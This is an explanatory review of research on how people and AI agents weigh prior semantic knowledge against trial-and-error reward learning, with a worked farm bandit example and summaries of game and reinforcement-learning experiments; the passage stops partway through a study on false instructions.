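# How people and AI agents choose between stored knowledge and trial and error

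## Two sources of guidance for a choice

A person or machine facing a new task can draw on two sources of guidance. One is general knowledge from before the task about what the things involved are, what they do and what they go with. The other is trial and error, in which the agent (any chooser, human or artificial) acts, sees what reward follows and adjusts its next choice. The two often agree, but when they disagree, some process has to settle which one controls the choice. Researchers call this process arbitration, and many models of it give each source a share of control between 0 and 1, called the arbitration weight.

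Suppose a farmer owns two fields, called "productive grassland" and "arid desert", and can plant one of them each season. The farmer has never harvested either, and the yields may not match the names. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) gave a version of this choice to several language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text how to continue a given text. Their version added a third field, "rocky hills". The grassland yielded 75 on average, the hills 50 and the desert 25. In a second condition, they swapped the names of the best and worst fields. Most of what follows needs only two fields.

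### Before the first harvest

The farmer has a preference before planting anything, based on stored semantic knowledge: crops need water, deserts have little of it, and a place where grass does well will probably suit wheat. *Semantic knowledge guides innovation and drives cultural evolution* (Yaman, Tian and Lindström, 2025) describes such knowledge as associations that link concepts to their properties and typical functions, and that are general enough to apply to new situations. People acquire it through experience and language. It need not include an understanding of mechanisms. For example, someone can know that fire heats and that plant fibres bind without knowing why.

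To guide a choice, this knowledge has to produce an expectation, called the semantic prior, about which action will bring the most reward. Suppose the farmer expects 70 from the grassland and 30 from the desert. The names are helpful labels if the yields support this expectation and misleading if they contradict it. Austin and colleagues used random strings such as "f4tjo5" as neutral labels, which give no reason to expect more from one option than the other.

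### Learning from the harvests

Once yields come in, the farmer can learn from them by a very simple rule. Let Q stand for the value the farmer currently assigns to a field and r for the yield of the latest harvest. After each harvest the farmer revises the value of the planted field:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

The term in brackets is the prediction error, the difference between what happened and what the farmer expected. The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, is the fraction of that error the farmer uses to update the expectation. Psychologists call the formula the Rescorla-Wagner rule. This kind of learning is model-free because the farmer adjusts an action's value from the rewards that followed it, without predicting what the action leads to.

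Values do not yet settle a choice. A common way to get from one to the other is the softmax rule, which for two fields reads

P(grassland) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(Q_grassland − Q_desert)))

With more options, the probability of choosing each one is its exp(βQ) divided by the sum of exp(βQ) over all the options. β controls how closely choice follows value. The farmer picks at random when β = 0 and always takes the field with the higher value when β is very large, however small the difference. *The relationship between anxious traits and learning about changes in stochasticity* applies this pair of equations to people choosing between two options, and treats β as a measure of their sensitivity to value.

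Suppose the names are misleading, and the grassland yields 25 every year while the desert yields 75. The farmer's prior is 70 for the grassland and 30 for the desert. The farmer learns with α = 0.5 and chooses with β = 0.1, so the probability of planting the grassland is initially 98%. The farmer happens to plant it three times in a row.

| Harvest | Value before | Yield | Prediction error | Value after | Probability of planting grassland next |
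|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 25 | −45 | 47.5 | 85% |
| 2 | 47.5 | 25 | −22.5 | 36.25 | 65% |
| 3 | 36.25 | 25 | −11.25 | 30.6 | 52% |

After three poor harvests, the grassland's estimated value is still slightly above that of the desert, which the farmer has never tried. Each harvest multiplies the remaining error in the prior by 1 − α, so after n harvests with the same yield r, the value is r + (1 − α)ⁿ(Q₀ − r), where Q₀ is the starting value. With α = 0.5, an eighth of the original error remains after three harvests. With α = 0.1, the farmer would need 21 harvests before the grassland's value dropped below the desert's value of 30. A farmer who averaged only the yields seen so far would discard the prior at the first harvest.

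Stored knowledge enters this calculation only through the starting value, Q₀, and many experiments set Q₀ without taking that knowledge into account. *Learning from imagined experiences via an endogenous prediction error*, for example, sets it to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 for every option, on the grounds that participants felt roughly neutral about all of them. This is sensible for such a task, but it means the fitted model cannot show what people already knew.

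### Predicting what an action leads to

In model-based control, by contrast, the agent has an internal model of which actions lead to which situations and what those situations are worth, and it chooses by working through the consequences. Kool, Cushman and Gershman, in *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems*, use the drive home from work to illustrate the difference. The habitual route is quick and takes no thought, but it is the wrong route on a day when the driver has promised to stop at a shop, and finding a better one requires a mental map and some planning.

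Suppose the farm's grassland grows wheat, its desert grows dates, and the price of wheat collapses. A farmer who plans can reason from field to crop to price and plant the desert next season. A model-free farmer has only a stored number for each field, and the grassland's number still reflects last year's price. It will fall only as the farmer keeps planting the grassland and earning less than expected.

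To tell the two kinds of control apart, experimenters train someone to work for a particular food, feed them that food until they want no more of it, and then test whether they keep working when no food follows. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (Dolan and Dayan, 2013) reviews studies in which people with little training cut back on the action that led to the unwanted food, while people with extensive training did not. Flexible control requires looking ahead, though, and the tree of possible futures grows with every step, so it soon demands an unrealistic amount of working memory.

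The two kinds of control also learn from different errors. A model-free learner corrects its values with reward prediction errors, like those in the table above. A model-based learner can correct its model with state prediction errors, which occur when an action leads to an unexpected situation, whatever that situation is worth. A farmer who sows the grassland expecting wheat and finds barley coming up has made a state prediction error, even if the two crops sell for the same price.

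### Bandits, exploration and regret

Without crops and prices, the farm is a bandit problem, which is a repeated choice among options, or arms, whose average rewards are unknown. The name comes from the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". Planting a field this year does not change which fields the farmer can plant next year, so there is almost nothing to plan. The problem is hard because the farmer must choose each season between exploiting, which means planting the field that looks best so far, and exploring, which means planting another to find out what it yields.

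Regret measures what the farmer loses along the way. For each season it is the average yield of the best field minus the average yield of the field the farmer planted, and total regret is the sum:

R = Σ (μ_best − μ_chosen)

Austin and colleagues divide this by the largest possible loss, so that 0 means choosing the best field every time and 1 means choosing the worst every time. With their three fields and ten turns, the largest loss is 10 × 50 = 500. An agent that tries each field once and then stays with the best loses 25 on one turn and 50 on another, for a score of 75/500 = 0.15. UCB1, a standard algorithm that adds a bonus to the estimated value of options it has rarely tried, also scores 0.15 when yields do not vary. It has no access to the names, so swapping them does not change its score. An agent that trusts the names can do better than 0.15, even reaching a perfect 0, or much worse.

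### Two distinctions that writers often merge

Model-based and model-free methods differ in how an agent arrives at a choice, by predicting consequences or by looking up a value. Stored knowledge and trial and error differ in when the agent learned, before the task or during it. All four combinations occur, including model-free choices from stored knowledge and model-based choices from knowledge gained by trial and error.

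| | Brought to the task | Gained in the task |
|---|---|---|
| **Chooses without predicting consequences** | A liking for whichever field has the more attractive name | A running value for each field, updated after every harvest |
| **Chooses by predicting consequences** | Reasoning that deserts are dry and that crops fail without water | A worked-out map of this farm: which field floods after a wet spring, and which crop survives it |

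An example for the top left cell comes from Austin and colleagues, who gave some fields names that were purely praise or blame, such as "phenomenal" and "repulsive". These names contain no information about soil or rain. A preference for the "phenomenal" field is still a semantic prior, since it comes from the meaning of a word and precedes any reward, but it doesn't require a model of farming. Austin and colleagues deliberately define semantic priors to include both associations that reflect real regularities in the world and associations that a language model picked up only because certain words tend to occur together.

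Most laboratory work on model-based control belongs in the bottom right cell. Tolman's rats are the classic case. As Dolan and Dayan recount, rats that had explored a maze without any reward later learned the way to food faster than rats new to the maze. The rats that had explored the maze had acquired a task model, a model of the present task's structure, during the experiment.

Much of the human evidence comes from what Kool and colleagues call the Daw two-step task. In one version, a participant chooses between two spaceships. Each flies to a different planet on 70% of its trips and to the other ship's usual planet on the remaining 30%. The participant then picks an alien, who may hand over treasure. Suppose a spaceship makes its rarer trip and the participant finds treasure. A model-free learner will tend to choose that spaceship again because the choice led to a reward. A model-based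 learner will tend to switch because the other spaceship is more likely to reach the same planet. People's choices show a mixture of the two patterns.

Participants have to learn where the spaceships go or hear it from the experimenter, and instruction can make a large difference. In one experiment in *Model-based learning retrospectively updates model-free values*, the experimenters told 21 participants only that the coloured shape they chose would affect which shapes came next, not that colour was the feature that mattered. As a group, the participants showed no detectable model-based influence on choice. Nine had scores on the model-based side of zero, about as many as chance would produce.

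Results from such tasks therefore concern knowledge acquired only a few minutes or hours earlier. They apply only by analogy to what a farmer has known about deserts since childhood, and the analogy may fail. Lifelong knowledge could be harder to dislodge than a newly learned diagram of spaceships, or take less effort to use.

### What "offline" means

Many authors call the knowledge a person or AI agent brings to a task "offline" and the knowledge gained during the task "online", but these words have other meanings in related fields.

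In machine learning, offline reinforcement learning means learning from data that has already been collected, without gathering more (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020, *Offline Reinforcement Learning*). The farmer would be doing the same by learning only from a ledger left by the previous owner. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that this is harder than learning by doing, because the learner cannot try the actions nobody took to see what would happen. If the previous owner planted only the grassland, the farmer cannot learn from the ledger how crops would grow in the desert.

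Neuroscientists use "offline" for what the brain does between choices. Momennejad, Otto and colleagues (2018), in *Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning*, contrast planning at the moment of decision with replay beforehand, in which the brain runs through past sequences and combines what it learned at different times. In *The roles of online and offline replay in planning*, participants learned just before a rest period that the rewards had changed. After the rest, their preferred moves overlapped by only 14% with their earlier ones, compared with 53% across the other rest periods. Brain recordings during the rest showed replay of the moves they were about to choose.

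*Offline World Models as Imagination Networks in Cognitive Agents* (Ranjan and Odegaard, 2025) uses "offline" and "online" in the senses closest to those in this report. It defines an offline world model as background knowledge that organises experience independently of any current task, and an online model as a task-specific representation that maps actions to outcomes. Its distinction emphasises whether the agent is pursuing a goal at the time. In this report, offline learning happens before the task starts, and online learning uses the outcomes of actions taken during the task. The farmer's winter thoughts about this farm's harvests therefore count as online, even if a neuroscientist would classify them differently. A language model's training on text counts as offline, and what it learns from rewards during a task counts as online.

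### Knowledge that is right, absent or wrong

An arbiter, meaning whatever carries out the arbitration, must handle three situations. The farmer's stored knowledge may be right, as when the grassland really is the better field. It may be absent, as when the fields have names like "f4tjo5" or when abstract symbols replace pictures of familiar objects, as in one condition that Yaman and colleagues set up. Or it may be wrong. Karolinska Institutet (2026), where two of those three researchers work, said when it announced their results that strong semantic priors can lead people to overlook discoveries that seem unreasonable.

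A policy that works well in one situation does badly in another. In the earlier example of two fields that always yield 75 and 25, a farmer with ten seasons who plants each field once and then keeps to the better one has a regret of 50, whatever the fields are called. With neutral names, a farmer who expects 50 from both fields and always plants the one with the higher estimated value has an average regret of only 25, because they stay if the first yield is 75 and switch at once if it is 25. A farmer who follows the same rule but starts from the prior of 70 against 30 has no regret if the names are right. If the names are wrong, this farmer (with α = 0.5) plants the grassland four times before switching, for a regret of 200. Trying both fields is therefore better than relying on the prior when the chance that the names are wrong exceeds one in four. For a slower learner with α = 0.1, who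 would plant the grassland in all ten seasons and have a regret of 500, the threshold is one in ten.

The farmer can't tell from the names what that chance is. Before the first harvest, wrong knowledge feels the same as right knowledge, and the harvests may not reveal the difference either. The farmer in the worked example was lucky to have expected 70, because that made a yield of 25 surprising. A farmer who liked the sound of "grassland" but had no figure in mind would see nothing wrong with 25. After a few seasons, that farmer would predict 25, harvest 25 and have no prediction error, even though the unplanted field next door was worth three times as much.

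## How stored knowledge guides choice, and what people do without it

In the farm example, stored knowledge only set the starting value of each field, and it could do little else with just two or three fields to choose from. Many everyday problems offer far more actions than anyone could try. In these problems, stored knowledge also affects which actions a person considers, how much one success changes what they expect from other actions, and what they think caused the success.

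Suppose someone has a stick, a log, a sharp stone, some plant fibre and two pots of paint, and can try to make new things by using one, two or three objects at a time, with repeats allowed. With n objects, there are n + n(n+1)/2 + n(n+1)(n+2)/6 possible attempts, which is 83 for six objects, 285 for ten and 1,770 for twenty. Someone who knows what the objects are for will ignore most of these, and will expect more from a stone tied to a stick than from a stone painted red. If red paint on a log turns out to be worth something, blue paint on a log becomes worth trying too. If the stone cuts well, the person will attribute this to its edge rather than its colour, and will expect other sharp things to cut.

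### Simulated inventors

Yaman and colleagues built a simulation and an experiment around a game of this kind. Players start with six basic items and can discover 178 more. They make each new item from one to three existing items and can then use it as an ingredient.

In the simulation, 100 agents play the game over many generations. An agent's knowledge consists of a vector for each item, which is a list of 16 numbers, and a small neural network that takes one item and estimates which others will combine with it:

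p(partner | item) = softmax(W₂ · ReLU(W₁x))

Here x is the item's vector, W₁ and W₂ are tables of adjustable weights, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities, as it did for the values of the fields. The vectors start close to zero and contain no useful information about which items are alike. Training uses only successful recipes. For an item in a recipe, it adjusts the weights and vectors to raise the probability of the item that went with it. Red paint and blue paint both combine with a log, so training gives them similar vectors. Word2vec, a method for learning the meanings of words from the words around them, works the same way.

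An agent makes ten attempts per generation. With the settings of the main simulation, each attempt goes as follows:

1. With probability 0.5, the agent looks at the highest-scoring agent and copies a recipe that it lacks and has the ingredients for.
2. Otherwise it works alone, and picks at random whether to use one, two or three items.
3. In 10% of these solo attempts, it also picks the items at random.
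4. In 81%, it picks the first item at random, takes the second from the network's prediction for the first, and takes the third from the prediction for the second.
5. In the remaining 9%, it recalls a successful recipe and replaces one ingredient with the item whose vector is closest.

Step 4 narrows the search, and step 5 generalizes from a success to similar items. After its ten attempts, the agent retrains its network on every recipe it has. Some agents then die, and more successful agents are more likely to become parents. Offspring inherit a parent's network but only the six basic items, so they have a rough guide to which items combine but still have to make every other item again.

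The offspring have this knowledge before the task begins, but their ancestors acquired it from the same recipes that the offspring now face. Although the inherited knowledge can be incomplete or imprecise, the simulation has no condition in which a change in the world has made it misleading.

Populations with such knowledge discovered far more items than populations that searched at random, a gain about as large as that from copying. Populations that had the knowledge and also copied found about twice as many items as populations that only copied. Copying gives an agent recipes it would not have found alone, and each new recipe is more training data for its network.

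Yaman and colleagues also compared the agents' vectors with those that Sentence-BERT, a language model, produced from the items' ordinary names. The similarities between items in the two sets of vectors had a rank correlation of 0.65. The agents had never seen text, so the agreement comes from the recipes, which largely follow common sense. A person's ordinary knowledge is therefore mostly right in this game.

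The agent arbitrates between steps 3 and 4 in a very simple way. It uses its knowledge in a fixed share of solo attempts, however well that knowledge has worked so far. In one set of runs, Yaman and colleagues let this share evolve from zero, and it settled at about 0.55. This is weak evidence that keeping many attempts random helps, or for any particular balance, because a share that drifted freely between 0 and 1 would also average about 0.5.

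### Familiar objects and abstract symbols

For the experiment, Yaman and colleagues recruited 1,243 people online to play the same type of game. About half saw pictures of familiar objects such as stones and logs. The others saw an abstract symbol for each object, but the recipes were identical. In each condition, about 210 people played alone and about 410 played in groups of six, where they could look up each other's discoveries and how to make them. A game lasted about ten minutes. Every new item earned points towards a cash bonus, and items further along the chain of recipes earned more.

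For comparison, the researchers ran bots that chose at random how many items to combine and then which ones. Bots in groups copied the highest-scoring bot whenever there was something to copy. Each bot made as many different attempts as people in the symbol condition, who averaged 68 when playing alone and 57 in groups.

Yaman and colleagues found that groups who saw familiar objects discovered about 73% more distinct items than groups who saw symbols (β = 0.55, standard error 0.06). The models they fitted to these counts give coefficients on a logarithmic scale, so a coefficient β corresponds to a ratio of exp(β). Individual players showed the same pattern.

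| Comparison of discoveries per player | β (standard error) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| People alone with objects, against bots alone | 0.34 (0.06) | 1.40 |
| People with symbols, against people with objects | −0.42 (0.06) | 0.66 |
| People alone with symbols, against bots alone | −0.07 (0.06) | 0.93 |
| People with objects in groups, against people with objects alone | 0.36 (0.06) | 1.43 |

People given symbols without meaning did no better than bots that combined items at random. The standard error is small enough that any advantage over the bots was probably below about 5%. Groups with symbols also found about as many different items as groups of bots (β = 0.07, standard error 0.09). They gained less than the bots did from being in a group, measured in discoveries per player.

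People's searches fit the account in the simulation. Yaman and colleagues used entropy, H = −Σ p log p, to measure how widely each player spread their attempts, where p is the share of attempts that went to each combination. H is zero for a player who always tries the same combination and highest for one who spreads attempts evenly. Entropy was lower with familiar objects than with symbols (β = −0.70, standard error 0.09), so people who knew what the items were concentrated on fewer combinations.

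After a discovery, people with familiar objects also tended to use items close in meaning to those that had just worked. They did this much less after a failure. With symbols, the difference between success and failure was not reliable (p = 0.16). A player who methodically tried one item with each of the others would also make similar consecutive attempts, but would do so whether or not the last one had succeeded.

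Within a single attempt, though, people favoured items that differed in meaning. An axe, for example, needs something that cuts and something to hold. To measure this preference, Yaman and colleagues compared each combination a player chose with the others the player could have made at that moment. They used only failed attempts, because successful combinations tend to contain unlike items (average similarity is 0.19 within successful combinations and 0.61 across all combinations). Had they included successes, they might have mistaken the structure of the game for the players' preferences. The preference for unlike meanings was much stronger with familiar objects than with symbols (β = −0.78 for the difference, standard error 0.08).

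### Was the fallback trial and error?

People in the symbol condition scored about as well as if they had chosen at random, but they consistently preferred to combine symbols that looked different from each other. The coefficient for similarity of visual structure was −1.00 with symbols and about −0.12 with familiar objects. In a model with more predictors, differences in colour also mattered more when the items had no meaning.

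Two other tendencies were stronger with symbols. One was to choose items that the player had rarely used, which Yaman and colleagues scored for each item as

U = √(log T / (t + 1))

where T is the number of attempts so far and t is the number that included the item. This resembles the bonus in UCB1, the bandit algorithm from the farm example, without the estimated value that UCB1 adds it to. The other was to choose items used recently. The two can go together, since an item that someone used for the first time a moment ago is both rarely and recently used. People sought out rarely used items in both conditions, but the evidence that they did so more with symbols is clear (χ² = 17.7, p < 0.001), as it is for recency (χ² = 14.5, p < 0.01). These χ² values measure the strength of the evidence rather than the size of the difference.

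None of these tendencies depends on reward. U measures how often a player has used an item, regardless of the result. Recency doesn't depend on the result either, and visual dissimilarity depends only on the pictures. Someone guided only by these cues would therefore not be a model-free learner. The cues are search heuristics, or rules of thumb about where to look next. Yaman and colleagues also included two measures closer to a learned value, namely how often an item had been part of a success and how many points it had earned. But when they describe what people fell back on, they emphasize visual cues, uncertainty and recency.

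Model-free learning was also of little use in this game. A recipe is rewarded only once, when it produces a new item, and a combination that has failed will always fail. The farmer's Q is useful because the same field is available again next season, but a value attached to a combination in this game has no further use once the player has tried it. A player could instead attach values to single items and prefer those that had worked before. This would help only to the extent that items that have worked once are more likely than others to work again.

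Experience in this game can teach people which attempts not to repeat, but avoiding repeats gave them no advantage over the bots because the researchers matched the number of *different* attempts. The finding that people performed at chance without meaning to guide them is therefore evidence about searching a large space without knowledge. It is only weak evidence about how well people learn from rewards when they face the same choice again.

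In both conditions, players looked at other people's discoveries more often after a run of failures. They also looked more often when their score was below the group's average, and this effect was stronger with symbols. People who were doing poorly seem to have turned to others' knowledge more readily when they had none of their own.

Yaman and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion, that the efficiency of human innovation comes mainly from accumulated semantic knowledge rather than general intelligence or reasoning. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because replacing the pictures of tools with squiggles prevents people from using either their knowledge of tools or any reasoning that depends on it. The researchers suggest that people may rely more on model-free learning where semantic knowledge is missing or unhelpful, and they leave how people choose between the two to future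 work.

### Choosing what opens up more choices

Stored knowledge can also help people look further ahead than the next discovery. *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game* (Brändle, Stocks and colleagues, 2023) analysed 4.7 million attempts by 29,493 players of the online game Little Alchemy 2. Players start with water, fire, earth and air and combine two elements at a time. They can create up to 720 elements, but only about one pair in 75 produces anything. The game offers no outside reward, yet players made 158 attempts on average, and 16 made more than 10,000.

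The researchers proposed that players seek empowerment, which here means creating elements that lead to many others. For example, life and clay make a human, which leads to 83 other elements, while life and space make an alien, which leads only to a UFO. Both combinations work, so a player who only wanted to make combinations that work would have no reason to prefer either one.

Players can't see the full set of recipes, so Brändle and colleagues needed a stand-in for their guesses. They took word vectors learned from Wikipedia and trained two neural networks on part of the game. One predicted whether a pair would work and the other what it would produce. For a pair a and b, they then calculated

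E(a, b) = p(success) × Σ p(result is e) × n(e)

where n(e) is the number of elements that e can lead to and the sum runs over all 720 elements. They used the networks' predictions only for pairs outside the training data.

This is model-based control using knowledge the player brings to the task. The player has to predict what an action will produce and what the product will be good for. The simulated inventors' networks predicted only which items go together, not what those items make.

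Both empowerment (β = 0.38) and a preference for rarely used elements (β = 0.22) helped predict which pairs people chose. Part of the empowerment effect is a wish to succeed, because a pair that produces nothing has no empowerment value. When Brändle and colleagues compared each chosen pair only with alternatives that had the same outcome, success or failure, the coefficient for empowerment (now calculated from the true recipes) was only 0.08, though still clearly above zero. People were also more likely to keep playing after creating empowering elements, whereas recent successes in themselves made them slightly more likely to stop.

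To test whether this depended on meaning, the researchers made two smaller games with identical recipes. They kept the pictures and names in Tiny Alchemy, while in Tiny Pixels they scrambled the pixels of each picture and gave the elements names such as "Vode" and "Froint". They paid participants in both games for new elements.

| | Tiny Alchemy (97 people) | Tiny Pixels (98 people) |
|---|---|---|
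| Average number of attempts | 466 | 159 |
| Average number of elements | 89 | 28 |
| Effect of empowerment on choice (β) | 0.30 | −0.05 |
| Effect of uncertainty on choice (β) | 0.09 | 0.09 |

In Tiny Pixels, where the elements had no meaning, people no longer preferred empowering combinations. They do not seem to have compensated by seeking uncertainty more, since their preference for rarely used elements stayed the same, whereas it grew in the experiment with tools. Even the evidence for that preference is uncertain, because when Brändle and colleagues checked their method on simulated players, they could not fully distinguish uncertainty-seeking from random choice.

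People found fewer elements in the game without meaning partly because they made fewer attempts. The averages in the table come to about one element for every five or six attempts in both games, although people who played longer may have been looking for harder ones. Removing the meaning made the game less rewarding to continue as well as harder to search.

Yaman and colleagues found no clear sign that empowerment guided their participants' choices, and suggest that the structure of their game or its direct reward feedback may explain this. Payment alone is unlikely to be the reason, because Tiny Alchemy players were also paid for discoveries and still favoured empowering combinations.

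Studies of children suggest that people can differ in how much they rely on a source of guidance, separately from what that source contains. In *Uncertainty-driven little alchemists*, Brändle, Kessler and colleagues (2024) found that children playing Little Alchemy relied less on empowerment than adults did and more on uncertainty, though the gap narrowed with age. A follow-up experiment showed that the children were using a different strategy, and ruled out the explanation that they had different ideas about what clay or fire can do. Children are also able to use empowerment, since *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration* cites work in which both children and adults used it as a cue to causal structure.

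### Names that help without predicting reward

The abstract symbols in these games removed the players' expectations about what would work, but the symbols were also hard to name. A name can help someone learn even when it gives no hint about reward.

The first of two tasks in *Name that state* (Radulescu, Vong and Gureckis, 2022) tested whether people choose better when features are easy to name. In it, 98 people repeatedly chose among three creatures, each with one of three colours and one of three shapes. In each round of 18 choices, the creature with one particular colour or shape paid off 75% of the time and the others 25%. Some rounds used colours and shapes that most people call by the same name, such as red, and others used ones with no agreed name. The colours in the two sets were about equally easy to tell apart. People chose correctly more often when the features were easy to name,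 though the effect was small (t(97) = 2.30, or about 0.23 standard deviations of the difference between conditions).

In the second task, people learned which of three keys went with each symbol. The hard-to-name symbols were rotated copies of the nameable ones, shown in the same order and with the same correct keys. People again did better with the nameable symbols (t(51) = 3.92), and the advantage grew when they had more symbols to learn at once.

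Nothing about the word "red" suggests that red creatures pay. The semantic prior is neutral in both conditions, and a model that lets stored knowledge in only through the starting values would predict no difference. Radulescu and colleagues let it in through the learning rate instead. They used CLIP, a neural network trained to match 400 million images with their captions, to estimate how confidently a picture can be named. For each feature f, CLIP gave a probability p(l) to each label l that people commonly used, and the researchers calculated

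H(f) = −Σ p(l) log p(l)  and  η(f) = 1 / (1 + exp(H(f)))

H is the same entropy measure as before, low when one label clearly fits and high when several fit about equally well. η(f) replaces the farmer's fixed α, so each feature has its own learning rate.

Average entropy was 1.42 for the easily named features and 1.92 for the others, which correspond to learning rates of about 0.19 and 0.13. In the farmer's single-value rule, ten harvests at the first rate would leave about 11% of the original error, and ten at the second would leave about 25%. The creature task is slightly more complicated, because the model values a creature by averaging the weights of its colour and its shape:

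V = ½w(colour) + ½w(shape)

After each choice, both weights of the chosen creature change by η(f)(R − V), where R is the reward. When the reward is surprising, the weight of a feature with a higher η changes more. Like people, simulated learners of this kind did better with nameable features, although the researchers had not set different parameters by hand for the two conditions.

This shows that differences in learning rate could produce the effect, but several other mechanisms could as well. *What's in a name* points to earlier evidence that people learn better about concrete pictures than about abstract ones, and suggests that silently naming pictures helps keep them in working memory. Yoo, Keglovits and Collins (2023), in *Lowered inter-stimulus discriminability hurts incremental contributions to learning*, found that gradual learning from outcomes suffers when the things people learn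 about are hard to tell apart, in looks or in meaning. Features without agreed names might be hard to learn about because they are easily confused, in which case the words themselves would matter less. Radulescu and colleagues leave open whether language is responsible, or whether nameable things are just more familiar and richer in associations. They also note that people might make up names during the task, whereas their model fixes each learning rate beforehand.

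This complicates the idea of a neutral condition in experiments on arbitration. Replacing "arid desert" with a random string removes the farmer's expectation about yields, but may also make the field harder to remember and slower to learn about. A drop in performance could come from either effect.

### Giving credit to the right feature

If meaning affects which features people learn about, the effect might outlast the task in which they learned. Habibi, Verbeke and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Anchors Facilitate Task Encoding in Continual Learning*, taught people to sort drawings of insects in three ways, by their legs, antennae or jaws. In one version, participants judged whether an insect preferred warm or cold places, high or low ground, and town or country. In the other, they judged whether it could live on a pink, blue or brown planet, answering yes or no. The sorting rules were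 the same in both versions, and participants had to discover them by trial and error. They already knew what words like "warm" and "cold" meant, but had to learn how antennae, for example, were linked to climate.

In the first experiment, with 265 people, those who learned with planets and those who learned with meaningful labels had similar accuracy during training. When the three tasks then came in mixed order without feedback, only the people who had learned with planets got worse. Written words worked as well as pictures of a sun or a snowflake.

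The labels might have helped only because each task had its own pair of answers, while the planets all shared "yes" and "no". To check, Habibi and colleagues gave another group pairs of shapes as answers, such as a triangle and a star. Meaningful labels still led to higher accuracy overall (p = 0.040), but this time both groups got worse in the mixed test, and their declines did not differ reliably (p = 0.103). Meaning seems to have helped, but separate answers may explain part of the protection against forgetting in the first experiment.

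Another 117 people did the sorting tasks and then a reward task with the same insects, in which they chose which of two insects was more likely to lay a golden egg. On average, insects with thin antennae laid one 65% of the time and those with thick antennae 35%. Legs and jaws did not predict the eggs by themselves, but combinations of features did. The labels from the sorting tasks gave no information about eggs, so any benefit from those tasks had to come from how people had learned to see the insects.

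Meaningful labels helped only slightly. The participants who learned with them and those who learned without them did not differ reliably in how often they chose the better insect (p = 0.288). When participants estimated each insect's chance of laying an egg on a scale from 0 to 100, the group with meaningful labels was off by 21.2 points on average and the other group by 21.9. This difference is statistically reliable (p = 0.013) but too small to matter much in practice.

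Habibi and colleagues also fitted a model in which each feature has its own value and its own weight in the choice. People who had learned with planets gave most weight to the antennae, while those who had learned with meaningful labels weighted all three features about equally. The researchers regard the even weights as more balanced attention. But antennae were the only feature that predicted reward on its own, so it made sense to give them more weight. Even weights would mainly help someone who went on to learn the combinations, and the group with meaningful labels did not shift towards learning about whole insects any faster than the other group.

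A task in which several causes act at once tests more directly how learners assign credit. If a machine has two parts and produces two results, there are four possible links between them. When each part causes one result, two of those links are real and two are coincidences, and an observer can't tell which are which from a single observation. A learner who strengthens all four will do well with familiar pairs of parts but may go wrong when the parts appear in new pairs.

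In one experiment, 100 people chose two parts for a "builder" robot, which then built another robot. They earned more the closer the new robot came to a target. For one group, each part produced a part of the same kind, so a head on the builder led to a head on the new robot. For the other group, each part always produced a part of a different kind. The first group relied more on the real links, relative to the coincidental ones, than the second group did. The difference was 0.88 on the scale of the choice model (95% interval 0.17 to 1.56). The first group's earnings also depended less on how often they had seen a particular target.

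Knowing that heads go with heads seems to have helped people credit the right part. It did not reliably help them with new combinations, where separating real links from coincidences should matter most. The researchers also fitted a learning model that estimated how strongly each person discounts coincidental links, and this estimate did not differ between the groups. When they ran the fitted models, stronger discounting gave no clear advantage specific to new combinations after the experiment's 72 rounds of training, but it did after 1,080. The experiment may therefore have been too short to show the benefit. It also had no group whose parts lacked familiar categories, so the difference in crediting the right part could mean that a correct expectation helped the first group, that a wrong one held back the second, or both.

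## What people do when stored knowledge is wrong

The robot-building task had no group without expectations, but *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) directly compared correct, missing and wrong knowledge.

### A game with swapped meanings

Their game looks like many old platform games. The player has to fetch a key and take it to a door, climbing ladders and avoiding spikes and an angry pink creature. Touching either danger restarts the game. The researchers asked people to finish as fast as they could but did not explain the goal. A different group of 120 people played each version, and the layout, the reward and the shortest route were the same in every version.

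In one version, plain coloured blocks replaced the objects. In another, the objects had misleading pictures. The creature and the spikes looked like coins and ice cream, the ladders looked like fire, and the key and the door looked like spikes and enemies.

| Version | Minutes to finish | Deaths | Different game states visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original objects | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
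| Swapped meanings | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |

Hiding the pictures' meanings behind blocks added 2.5 minutes to players' time, while swapping the pictures to reverse their meanings added 4.3, so wrong knowledge was worse for these players than no knowledge. The difference in time between the two conditions is statistically significant (p < 0.05), but Dubey and colleagues report no such test for deaths or states visited.

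These players had learned what spikes and ice cream were long before the game, but they still overcame that knowledge within minutes. Some of the mistakes are easy to correct, because a player who runs towards the ice cream dies at once. Others are harder, because a player who takes the key for a spike will avoid it and so won't find out that it is safe. The averages don't show how much of the delay came from each kind of mistake.

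A smaller error in players' knowledge also slowed them down. In a version where everything looked normal, pressing "up" was no longer enough to climb a ladder, and players had to alternate between left and right as well. They took 3.6 minutes, twice as long as in the original game.

Even with swapped pictures, much of what players knew was still right. They could see where the objects were, and they knew that things that stand out are worth investigating. When the researchers covered every space on the platforms with coloured blocks, most of which hid nothing, people needed 7.7 minutes and died 20 times on average.

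The researchers also tested a learning program that started with no such knowledge, using a simpler game. It needed about 4 million key presses whether or not the objects were recognizable. People needed about 3,000 with recognizable objects and 6,500 without. Even without recognizable objects, the program needed hundreds of times as many key presses as people did.

### False instructions

It is hard to measure exactly what someone believes about ice cream, so experimenters have more control if they plant a false belief themselves. In *Instructional control of reinforcement learning* (Doll, Jacobs and colleagues, 2009), participants chose between symbols that gave rewards with different probabilities, after experimenters falsely told them that a particular symbol had the highest or the lowest chance of reward. The false information continued to drive their choices despite what they experienced.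 As with the two-step task, the results apply to stored semantic knowledge only by analogy.

*The Role of Frontostriatal Systems in Instructed Reinforcement Learning* (Tardiff, Graves and Thompson-Schill, 2018) reports a similar experiment and analyses data from 103 people. Participants saw six Japanese characters in three fixed pairs, labelled AB, CD and EF, and had to learn which character in each pair was correct more often. The instructions said D had the best chance of being correct. In fact, D was the worse character in its pair and was correct exactly as often as F, the worse character in a pair the instructions didn't mention.

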